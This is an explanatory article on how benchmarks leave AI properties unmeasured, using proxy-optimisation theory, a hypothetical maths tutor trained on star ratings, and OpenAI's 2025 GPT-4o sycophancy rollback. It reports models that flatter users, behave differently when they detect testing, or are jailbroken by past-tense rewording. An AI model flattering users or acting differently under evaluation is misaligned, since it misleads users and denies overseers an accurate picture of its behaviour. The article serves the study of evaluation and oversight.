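# Leaving a Property of an AI System Unmeasured: When It Is Justified, What It Risks, and How to Record and Revisit It

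## What it means to leave a property out of a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems or successive versions of one system. An AI system has many properties (capabilities, tendencies or effects on people that someone could in principle assess), but a benchmark can measure only a few, so whoever builds it has to choose which to include. Most omissions do no harm, but readers can't tell from the score which ones do.

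### Benchmarks, proxies and Goodhart's law

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, divides a benchmark into a test dataset and a metric. The dataset is separate from the training data, and each item typically pairs an input with the desired output. The metric is the rule that turns a system's outputs into a degree of success, usually a single number. Evaluation is a broader term that covers any organised assessment of a system, including expert testing and user studies. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction, and treats benchmarks as the standardised part of evaluation that makes results comparable across models and over time.

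A benchmark's final score is nearly always a proxy, a measurement that stands in for what people care about. Proxies can fail without anyone noticing. Eriksson and colleagues cite an image classifier that identified collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy. It was actually detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition, and its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains.

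Optimisation pressure is any process that makes some behaviours of a system more likely because they score better. Training is the obvious case, but a company also applies pressure when it ships the higher-scoring of two candidate versions, or keeps whichever design brings users back. The score may not match what developers want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of developers who train a model to predict the next word when they want a helpful and accurate product. Benchmarks also attract this pressure. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that a task precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for, and that some evaluation platforms now also serve as training platforms.

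Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This is much of the appeal of leaving a property unmeasured. Nobody can train on a score that does not exist, though the property itself may still change.

### A tutor that pupils rate

In an invented example, a company sells schools a maths-tutoring assistant built on a language model. After each session, the pupil rates the tutor from one to five stars. The company trains the model on these ratings and, when choosing between two versions, ships the one with the higher average. It also runs a benchmark of several hundred maths problems to check whether the tutor's solutions are correct.

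Then a teacher writes in to say that pupils who have used the tutor all term seem to do badly in written exams, where they do not have it. Dependence here means that pupils do worse without the tutor than they would have done had they never used it. Neither the star ratings nor the maths problems measure dependence, so the makers have to decide whether to measure it.

Measuring this would take comparable groups of pupils, an unaided exam and probably a full term. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that harms of this kind, including skill displacement, build up over months of use, and that static tests before release cannot detect them even in principle. This is an argument rather than a finding, and it applies only to static tests, so a term-long trial could well detect the effect. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, but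 add that it is hard to tell a short-term adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change. The makers therefore have reason to suspect the effect, but they have not measured it, and doing so would be expensive.

### Exclusion, omission and the forms exclusion takes

An exclusion is a decision, made for a reason, not to measure a property or not to use its measurement in a given way. An omission is a property that went unmeasured because nobody considered it. If the tutor's makers discuss dependence and decide that a term-long trial costs too much, they have made an exclusion, perhaps a bad one. If neither the teacher nor anyone else had raised the matter, dependence would have been an omission. Both look the same on the results page, but an exclusion has a reason that other people can challenge.

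Readers of published benchmarks can seldom tell the two apart. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. It classed 170 as tests of risks that the designers had defined beforehand, with fixed triggers. Another 33 searched for new instances of partly understood risks, five drew on failures documented elsewhere in machine-learning research, and two looked for behaviour nobody had foreseen. Only 72 of the 210 (34%) stated which risks they left uncovered. That figure probably overstates the number of recorded exclusions, because designers can name a gap without giving a reason for it.

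Exclusion comes in four forms. From strongest to weakest, with the tutor as the example:

1. Nobody measures the property. No one ever tests the pupils without the tutor.
2. Only restricted parties measure it. A university team tests the pupils under a confidentiality agreement, and the company's engineers never see the exam papers.
3. The developer measures it and does not publish the result. The company runs the trial every term and keeps the figures to itself.
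4. The developer measures it, and may publish it, but keeps the result out of training and, as far as possible, out of the choice between versions. This is a held-out measure.

The second form is common for dangerous capabilities, where the test materials may be hazardous. The third seems to be ordinary practice in industry. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks. Those working in companies said that for these decisions they relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) rather than published benchmarks. Five interviews are too few to establish how widespread this is.

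The first three forms can look identical from outside. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, report no score on GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of hard science questions. The public record does not show whether their developers never ran the test or ran it and withheld the result. Incentives probably explain some of these gaps. Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers issued at release and found that coverage of social impacts was sparse and that reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. Only the developer can report some facts with authority, such as the working conditions of content moderators, and interviews with developers indicated that such disclosures get low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a rule.

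### Unmeasured does not mean unoptimised

Whether anyone measures a property is independent of whether anyone is trying to change it, and the tutor has an example of every combination.

| | Something rewards it | Nothing rewards it |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone measures it** | Pupils' satisfaction: the stars are both the measurement and the training signal | Knowledge of chemistry: the company runs a public chemistry test once for its product sheet, and no rating of a maths session depends on it |
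| **Nobody measures it** | Flattery: pupils give more stars to a tutor that praises them, so training on stars increases praise | Skill at composing chess problems: no test covers it and no pupil asks for it |

Flattery is the troublesome entry. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become sycophantic. Dependence may belong in the same cell. Pupils stuck on homework might well give five stars for a full solution and two for a hint, and each round of training would then move the tutor towards replies that leave pupils less practised. Or pupils might like hints, and dependence would fall without anyone having tried to reduce it. Leaving dependence unmeasured doesn't affect which of these happens, because it removes only the pressure that measuring dependence would have put on training and leaves the pressure from the star ratings unchanged.

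### How much public benchmarks leave out

The best-known count of the gaps uses European rules as its standard. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a Code of Practice sets out those duties in detail. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that adherence to the Code is voluntary but brings a presumption of conformity with the Act. The Code names four risks that every such provider must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It also lists capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) that contribute to those risks.

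In *Bench-2-CoP* (August 2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues asked how many existing benchmark questions touch each item on that list of 13 capabilities and nine propensities. They went through the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and picked five commonly used benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), BBQ (social bias), Big Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA and TruthfulQA. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer benchmark that none of those documents had cited. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. Experts labelled a sample of 597 by hand, and the team tested three language models against the experts' labels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, and the team used it to label the full set.

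Each share in the table is the percentage of a benchmark's questions that have the label, averaged over the six benchmarks so that MMLU's size does not dominate the result. A question can have several labels, so the shares do not add up to 100%.

| Category | Type | Questions | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | Propensity | 104,640 | 61.62% |
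| Lack of performance reliability | Propensity | 36,258 | 31.19% |
| Discriminatory bias | Propensity | 56,249 | 17.20% |
| Tendency to use capabilities harmfully | Propensity | 1,857 | 12.35% |
| Processing text, images and other media | Capability | 9,502 | 7.86% |
| Long-horizon planning | Capability | 851 | 3.04% |
| Manipulation, persuasion, deception | Capability | 642 | 0.93% |
| Lawlessness | Propensity | 1,353 | 0.78% |
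| Self-reasoning | Capability | 11 | 0.23% |
| Misalignment with human intent | Propensity | 813 | 0.16% |
| Control of physical systems | Capability | 277 | 0.15% |
| Use of tools and computers | Capability | 191 | 0.14% |
| Learning new tasks adaptively | Capability | 169 | 0.13% |
| Harmful goal pursuit, power-seeking | Propensity | 15 | 0.10% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Capability | 31 | 0.02% |
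| CBRN capabilities | Capability | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | Capability | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | Capability | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | Capability | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research and development | Capability | 0 | 0% |
| Colluding with other AI systems | Propensity | 0 | 0% |
| Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI systems | Propensity | 0 | 0% |

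The large totals overstate how well the benchmarks cover these properties. Most of the questions counted under "hallucination" are MMLU exam questions, and a wrong answer to one counts as a hallucination. Nearly all the questions under "misalignment" also come from MMLU, and they mostly test knowledge of ethical theories.

The zeros should also be read with care, because Prandi and colleagues counted only six benchmarks, all of them public. They left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, and question-and-answer tests are poorly suited to finding out whether a system would copy itself to another machine. Their own survey of company documents lists OpenAI and Anthropic as users of a biosecurity test, SecureBio, that is not among the six. They also acknowledge that companies commission confidential tests from outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. They say they meant to measure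 what companies publicly offer as evidence, which is fair, but some readers have claimed more than the result supports. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), for example, repeats the zeros as true of the "entire public benchmark corpus".

Private testing covers some of the properties in the nearly empty rows. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because pre-deployment testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Developers are not neglecting a property when their tests of it can change the terms of a release, but a count of public questions does not include those tests.

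Public coverage has also grown. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks, which include loss of control. They ran 1,188 items from these benchmarks on 18 models, in reworded form and in simulated deployments. On loss of control, average scores by company ranged from about 25 to 75 out of 100, where higher is safer. Across the models, scores dropped by 14 to 37 points when the team counted each item's worst result instead of the average. The team describes its coverage as uneven. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists nine benchmarks that focus mainly on interactions between AI systems, where the 2025 count found nothing. None of the nine yet tests how failures cascade from agent to agent in real deployments.

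### The evaluation gap

Filling every row of that table would still leave what Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. Results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. This is partly because many benchmarks have low construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. A multiple-choice format, for instance, lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Testers also cannot foresee every way a system might fail. For example, researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

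Even a sound test may be a poor guide to how a system behaves in use. In one study that the report describes, language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Models have also become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to behave differently during the test. Similarly, the tutor could solve all of the several hundred maths problems in its benchmark while the pupils who use it get worse at maths.

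## What optimisation does to a property nobody measures

Each round of training on pupils' star ratings may make pupils more or less dependent on the tutor, even though nobody measures this. The direction of the change depends largely on whether pleasing pupils and teaching them draw on the same limited resource, such as the minutes in a session. Economists and computer scientists have studied the question with mathematical models that are simple enough to work through by hand and give a benchmark builder some idea of which unmeasured properties to worry about.

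### A score with an attribute missing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a designer who cares about more things than the score counts. They describe the state of the world as a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the designer values. The model has four other parts:

- A value function, U, gives the overall worth of a state and rises whenever any attribute rises.
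- A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so all of them use up a shared resource.
- Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.
- The proxy is a score that rises with some of the attributes (J of them, where J is less than L) and ignores the rest.

An optimiser then changes the state of the world in small steps until the proxy is as high as it can go, and the designer knows nothing else about the route it takes.

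Under their Theorem 1, if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor there. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some of the resource. Using that resource on an attribute the proxy counts would raise the proxy, so the proxy was not yet at its maximum and the process had not settled. In the tutor's case, any minute a pupil still spends struggling with a problem could have gone on something that earns stars.

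The proof does not use U, so the theorem does not yet show that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the final state may even be the best one available. That depends on how much people value what they lost.

### The tutor on a budget of 100

Let *a* be how pleasing the tutor's answers are and *d* be how much a pupil learns to do unaided. More of one means less of the other, with *a* + *d* = 100, and the value of a session is √*a* + √*d*. The square roots give each attribute diminishing returns, so its first few points add more value than its last few. The tutor starts at *a* = 20, and the company trains it on star ratings, which in this example depend only on *a*.

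| Pleasing answers (*a*) | Unaided learning (*d*) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 35 | 65 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 65 | 35 | 14.0 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Up to *a* = 50 the training does some good, because the tutor was rather austere to begin with. Between 50 and 80 the whole gain disappears, and beyond 80 pupils are worse off than at the start. The last point of *a* reduces value by more than the move from 80 to 90 does, and by more than the first 30 points added.

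The star ratings climb steadily throughout and don't show the turn at 50. If the makers check at that point, they will find a better tutor and correctly conclude that training on ratings has worked, and they may then continue training.

So the harm depends on both what the score leaves out and how hard the company optimises. One light round of training might take the tutor from 20 to 40. A company that uses the same incomplete score but retrains every week, releasing the best of 20 candidates each time, will move the tutor much further along the table.

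Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a larger example, a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Its designers could include only two of these in the proxy. Whichever two they chose, value eventually fell below its starting level.

### How large the loss can be

Theorem 2 in the same paper gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. For any level of value u, consider the set of states that satisfy the constraint and are worth at least u, ignoring the floors. The condition is that this set is compact for every u, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or worth less than u. The condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every u, however low, a low enough floor under a missing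 attribute guarantees that optimisation drives value down to u or below. Diminishing returns are enough to meet the condition if value and cost are both sums of separate terms, one per attribute, and the marginal cost of each attribute never drops below some positive minimum.

The result depends heavily on the floor. Unaided learning in the example cannot go below zero, so value cannot go below 10, a loss of about a quarter. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects on these grounds that compactness does not establish that anyone ends up worse off. A tutor that began poor at both things, with *a* = 20 and *d* = 20, would be worth only 8.9, so optimising it all the way to 10 would be an improvement. Neth also points out that compactness rules out every value function with a limit to how bad things can get, even though a bad proxy can do damage under such a function too.

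Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some missing attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Together with Theorem 1, the condition implies that optimising the proxy for long enough leaves people worse off than if nobody had optimised anything. The tutor that starts at 20 and 80 meets the condition, because no session without unaided learning is worth more than 10.

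This condition is the most useful of those available to someone building a benchmark, because it needs no formula. The builder asks whether people would be worse off than they are now if the property fell as low as it could while everything in the score rose as high as possible. The makers of a maths tutor can answer no for skill at composing chess problems and stop thinking about it, but they can't answer no for unaided learning.

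These results all describe where optimisation ends up, but real training seldom gets that far because companies run out of budget, change the score or replace the model. Theorem 1 includes no rate, as Neth acknowledges, and it allows a missing attribute to improve for some time before it declines. It gives the makers a reason to expect sustained optimisation to harm learning, but they can't use it to predict whether next term's exam results will be worse.

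### Remedies that need some measurement

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that some changes to the set-up avoid the loss, such as making the optimiser hold constant every attribute missing from the proxy. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, but there may be no gain to make. With unaided learning fixed at 80 and a budget of 100, pleasing answers are already at their maximum of 20. The method helps only if the system has been wasting some of its resource, or if the proxy counts several attributes and shifting resource between them can raise value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also concede that it is hard to stop a system from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

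Another remedy is for the designer to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either issue a new proxy or switch the system off. Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once, because the system might destroy a great deal of a missing attribute for a tiny gain in the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimiser, which cuts a missing attribute only to free resources for attributes in the proxy. The designer then builds each proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the change in value per unit of resource spent on them. If the system changes slowly enough between checks, every step is an improvement. The process converges on the best possible state if the designer combines the two remedies, holding the missing attributes constant and always building the proxy from the most and least sensitive attributes.

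At the start of the tutor's training, a little more of the budget adds 0.112 to value if it goes to pleasing answers and 0.056 if it goes to unaided learning, so the makers are justified in leaving learning out of the score and counting only pleasing answers. At *a* = 50, value is equally sensitive to both. Beyond that point, value is more sensitive to learning, and the same exclusion does harm. This happens only because training has moved the tutor, since nobody's values have changed.

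Neth objects that this remedy requires the designer to measure every attribute, and overall value as well, to know the sensitivities. Someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth prefers a cruder rule, which is to optimise until things seem to be getting worse overall, then stop and look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only the direction of change, but even that can be hard to establish, because harm may appear late or have another cause. Exam results come once a term, by which time the company may have shipped several versions, and a new syllabus could lower marks by itself. Still, a termly check on whether pupils' unaided work is getting better or worse needs far less precision than a measure good enough to train on, and without some such check the makers can't know when to stop.

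### Weakening the reward on what can be measured

Economists studied much the same problem in designing pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested, and preferred a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics can be right even if the test is accurate.

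In their model a teacher divides effort between basic skills (task 1) and higher-order thinking (task 2). The school can measure only task 1, with some noise, and pays a salary plus a bonus, α₁, for each unit of measured performance. If the teacher does some of both tasks, the best bonus is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂) / [1 + r σ₁² (C₁₁ − (C₁₂)² / C₂₂)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B₁, B₂ | What the school gains from a little more effort on task 1 and on task 2 |
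| C₁₁, C₂₂ | How quickly further effort on each task becomes more burdensome to the teacher |
| C₁₂ | How much effort on one task adds to the burden of further effort on the other (negative if it lightens that burden) |
| r | The teacher's aversion to risk |
| σ₁² | The variance of the noise in the measurement of task 1 |

The denominator accounts for noise. A noisy test makes the bonus risky, and a cautious teacher wants compensation for that risk, so the school does better with a smaller bonus.

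The numerator is the school's direct gain from task 1, adjusted for the resulting change in task 2, which nobody measures. The teacher gets no bonus for task 2 and does only as much of it as she is willing to do for its own sake. Each extra unit of effort on task 1 changes her effort on task 2 by −C₁₂/C₂₂. Since C₂₂ is always positive, the direction of the change depends on the sign of C₁₂. She puts less effort into task 2 if C₁₂ is positive, which makes the tasks substitutes, and more if it is negative, which makes them complements.

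Suppose the test has no noise and the school values both tasks equally, with B₁ = B₂ = 1. If the tasks do not interact, the best bonus is 1. If each extra unit of basic skills reduces higher-order thinking by half a unit, the best bonus drops to 0.5. If it adds half a unit instead, the best bonus is 1.5. If it reduces higher-order thinking by half a unit but the school values higher-order thinking three times as much as basic skills, the formula gives −0.5, a penalty for better test scores. A teacher could escape a penalty by deliberately letting scores drop, so in practice the school may do best to pay no bonus, even with a perfect test.

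*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this result to the rewards that developers use in training. If some important outcomes cannot be rewarded, it may be better not to reward an easily measured one either. This suggests that the tutor's makers should train less hard on stars while they cannot measure learning. Excluding a property from measurement is therefore a reason to put less weight on the scores that remain.

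Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do some work without a bonus, which is why teachers on a fixed salary still teach some higher-order thinking. The comparison with teachers is weak here because a language model has no such willingness. The nearest equivalent is behaviour left over from earlier training. Lighter training on star ratings will preserve some of the tutor's tendency to give hints, but only if it had that tendency before the company began training it on the ratings.

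Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss ways to protect an unmeasured task that don't involve the bonus. One is to restrict what else the worker may do, which they find most useful when performance is hard to measure. For the tutor, this might be a rule against showing a full solution before the pupil has made an attempt. Another is to split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The tutor's makers could train one model hard on checking pupils' working, where right and wrong are clear, and only lightly train the model that talks to pupils.

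### Substitutes and complements

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, all attributes draw on one resource, so at the limit of what is possible, raising one attribute requires lowering another. The argument for Theorem 1 depends entirely on this trade-off. If lowering an attribute missing from the score frees nothing that could raise the score, optimisation does not favour lowering it. The theorem also assumes that an optimiser can change each attribute separately, whereas one change to a real system often affects several. For example, a clearer explanation may please a pupil and also teach her something.

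Some evidence suggests that AI capabilities behave more like complements, meaning that improving one tends to improve others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' estimated capabilities on nine benchmarks that AI companies had optimised for and ten that they had not. The estimates were higher on the first group by only about a sixth of a year's progress, which was not statistically significant. A company that leaves out one more reasoning test is therefore probably not letting its models get worse at reasoning. But the comparison covers only skills that already had benchmarks, and it does not cover effects on users, such as dependence.

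Properties can also be complements at first and substitutes later. While a tutor is bad, fixing its muddled explanations raises both ratings and learning. Once its explanations are good, the easiest remaining way to raise ratings may be to do the student's homework. In the earlier example, a tutor at *a* = 20 and *d* = 20 has 60 points of unused budget, and both attributes can rise until it is gone. A developer who saw both rise through the first year could easily conclude that learning would keep improving without attention, but that would stop being true once the budget ran out.

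The same reasoning applies when people leave a property unmeasured because it correlates with one they measure. Neth notes that Theorem 1 requires only that the proxy rise with the attributes it counts, so it also covers a proxy that people use only because it usually accompanies something they value. Among ordinary lessons, the ones that pupils rate highly may well be the ones that teach them most. Training on ratings moves the tutor away from ordinary lessons, and if what earns high ratings competes for time with what helps pupils learn, the correlation weakens as training continues. A correlation measured before training is therefore poor evidence about the trained tutor.

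### Why counting every attribute may not be enough

Measuring dependence and adding it to the score can also fail, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, using a similar attributes framework. They consider proxies that include every attribute people care about and rise with each of them, but that may weigh the attributes differently from how people do. They assume that the set of possible states has limits in every direction. The frontier of that set consists of the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling.

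They prove that optimising a proxy of this kind can reduce value to some level η or lower, from any starting point and by any optimisation method, if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less. Their example is an agent that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. Its objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Under some weightings, it still sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

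The tutor can fail in the same way. Suppose the makers measure unaided learning perfectly and train on the score *a* + 0.9*d*. With a budget of 100, this score is 90 if the whole budget goes to learning, 100 if it all goes to pleasing answers, and in between for any mixture. Optimisation therefore ends at *a* = 100 with a value of 10, as it did when nobody measured learning. Raising the weight to 1.1 puts the whole budget into learning instead, and the value is again 10. Both weights fail because the score lacks the diminishing returns that make a balance worth having.

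*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes another failure in which no attribute is missing. In its example, a system waits, usually for a long time, in a state with a value of 0. It can then pass through an intermediate state with a value of −1 to reach a goal with a large value, M, after which it returns to the waiting state. People want it to reach the goal as often as possible. Suppose the score gives a small credit, say M/20, for being in the intermediate state, because that state leads to the goal. If the waits are long enough, the system scores higher by staying in the intermediate state permanently. This is the worst possible result, because the system loses 1 in real value at every step and never reaches the goal. The makers of the tutor could cause the same failure by rewarding the number of practice questions that pupils attempt.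 Practice leads to learning, but a tutor trained on that count might score highest by setting very easy questions indefinitely.

Adding a property to the score therefore creates its own risks, although these results do not show that the risks are large. Cross and colleagues stress that they have proved only that harmful proxies exist, and that they have no estimate of how often training would produce one. Optimising a proxy that counts everything is also at least guaranteed to end on the frontier. It can reach the worst state only if the set of possible states has an unusual shape, which they describe as not very natural.

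They conclude that designers should limit optimisation as well as improve the proxy, and they mention quantilisers, systems that choose from the top-scoring options instead of always taking the best one. The tutor's makers could do something similar by choosing the version to ship at random from the best-rated tenth of the candidates.

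## Finding out whether an unmeasured property is being optimised

The tutor's makers can find out with fairly little effort, and without a term-long trial, whether their own process favours dependence. They list everything that makes one behaviour of the model likelier to survive than another, work out whether each item favours dependence or discourages it, and then test those guesses on the model they already have. This can show whether something is pushing the tutor towards encouraging dependence, but not how dependent pupils will become.

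### Listing the channels of pressure

Most developers put optimisation pressure on their systems in more ways than they would name at first. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps used to train and test ChatGPT's models, each of which can favour a property that nobody wrote down. The company first trains a model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like them. The company then puts a candidate version through automated evaluations, hands-on testing by staff, safety checks and small A/B tests, which give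 some users the new version and compare the results.

For every channel, the makers ask whether more of the property would raise the score. They can't see dependence in a single reply, so they ask instead about a behaviour that plausibly leads to it, such as giving a full solution before the pupil has tried the problem.

| Channel | In the tutor's case | Would more full solutions raise the score? |
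|---|---|---|
| Reward signals | Training on pupils' stars | Probably, since a pupil stuck on homework wants the answer |
| Rater preferences | Paid adults compare pairs of replies before any pupil sees the model | Probably, since a complete answer looks better than a hint to someone who isn't trying to learn |
| Choice between versions | The version with the higher average rating ships | Same direction as the stars |
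| A/B tests | Two groups of schools use different versions for a fortnight, and the company compares stars and completed homework | Yes, homework gets finished sooner |
| Product metrics | Sessions per pupil per week | Unclear |
| Public leaderboards | A website ranks tutors by the share of replies with a correct final answer | Yes, a hint has no final answer and counts as wrong |

The product metric's effect is unclear. A full solution ends a session quickly, which may reduce the count. But a pupil who can't work alone comes back more often, so the metric may reward dependence itself, whatever form the replies take. Inspecting the replies wouldn't reveal this, so the makers should record it as a channel they can't yet assess.

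Some of the guesses can be checked against old files. Suppose the company has run 11 A/B tests and kept both versions each time. If the winning version gave more full solutions in nine of the 11, the choice between versions has probably been favouring full solutions, because 11 tosses of a fair coin would give nine or more heads only about 3% of the time. The company can also ask every released version the same questions, in order of release, and count the full solutions. A steady rise would show the combined effect of all the channels, including any the company forgot to list, but not which one was responsible.

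### The best-of-n probe

The makers can run a quick experiment to see what a reward would favour before anyone trains on it. They sample *n* replies to a question from the current model and keep the one with the highest reward. They repeat this for many questions and check whether the property is more common among the kept replies than among ordinary ones.

This imitates training because both processes start from what the model already does and shift probability towards the replies that score well. The probe does so by discarding the losers, and training does so by changing the model. The size of the shift has an exact formula. Let *u* be the share of the model's own replies to a question that a given reply outscores. For an ordinary reply, every value of *u* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of *n* independent replies, high values are likelier, by a factor of *n* · *u*ⁿ⁻¹.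 The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, is the average of the logarithm of that factor over the winners. Since ln *u* averages −1/*n* among the winners,

D = ln n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For *n* = 64, the formula gives 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). This means selection makes the winning replies about 24 times as likely as they were before, on a geometric average. The formula assumes that no two replies tie, and ties make the divergence smaller. If the reward is pass or fail and half the replies pass, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, however many replies the makers sample.

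Developers often track the same divergence during reinforcement learning, to stop a model from drifting too far from its starting point. If the tutor's last training run moved it by about 3 nats, *n* = 64 is a reasonable imitation. Imitating a run that moved it by 10 nats would take about 60,000 replies per question, so for heavy training the makers have to extrapolate from smaller values of *n*. The match is rough even when the divergences are equal, because two models can move the same distance in different directions.

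In the tutor's case, the makers pick 200 real questions from pupils and sample 64 replies to each. Pupils can't rate 12,800 replies, so a model trained on past ratings predicts how many stars each would get. For each question, the makers take the first reply as the baseline, then the one with the highest predicted rating among the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. Someone who doesn't know which group a reply came from marks whether it gives a full solution. The makers then repeat the selection on the same replies, using an automatic check for mathematical errors instead of the predicted ratings. All the figures are invented.

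| Replies sampled (*n*) | Maximum divergence (nats) | Full solutions among 200 winners, chosen by predicted stars | Full solutions among 200 winners, chosen by error check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 100 | 61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 127 | 63 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 136 | 62 |

With 200 questions, chance moves each count by about six or seven, so the rise from 60 to 136 is far too large to be luck. Full solutions tend to get more stars, but they don't do better on the error check. More than half of the increase appears by *n* = 4, which suggests that even light training on stars would change the tutor a good deal. Pupils may be rewarding length, since full solutions are long. The makers would need to know whether this is so to repair the reward, but training on stars would produce more full solutions either way.

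A flat result is weaker evidence than a steep one, because the probe can only select from replies the model already gives. Selection makes any reply at most *n* times more likely, so when *n* is 64, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 replies can rise to at most 64 in 10,000. Training has no such limit, because each round builds on the last. Ten successive rounds of learning perfectly from the better of two replies would have the same effect as choosing the best of 1,024, which is 5.9 nats from the original model. The makers should therefore repeat the probe after each round of training, and certainly whenever the reward changes.

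### How OpenAI missed sycophancy in GPT-4o

The best-documented case of a developer optimising a property it was not measuring is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

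On 2 May, OpenAI published the longer account. The update had combined several changes, including some to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably increased it further because users can prefer agreeable responses.

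A harmless signal can become harmful when its weight increases. Suppose that a flattering reply loses 0.3 points on the primary signal and gains 0.4 on the thumbs signal. If thumbs count for half as much as the primary signal, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.1 points, so training reduces flattery. If they count equally, flattery raises the combined reward by 0.1 points, so training increases it. Probing each signal separately would show that one rewards flattery and the other penalises it, but only probing the combined reward would show the net effect.

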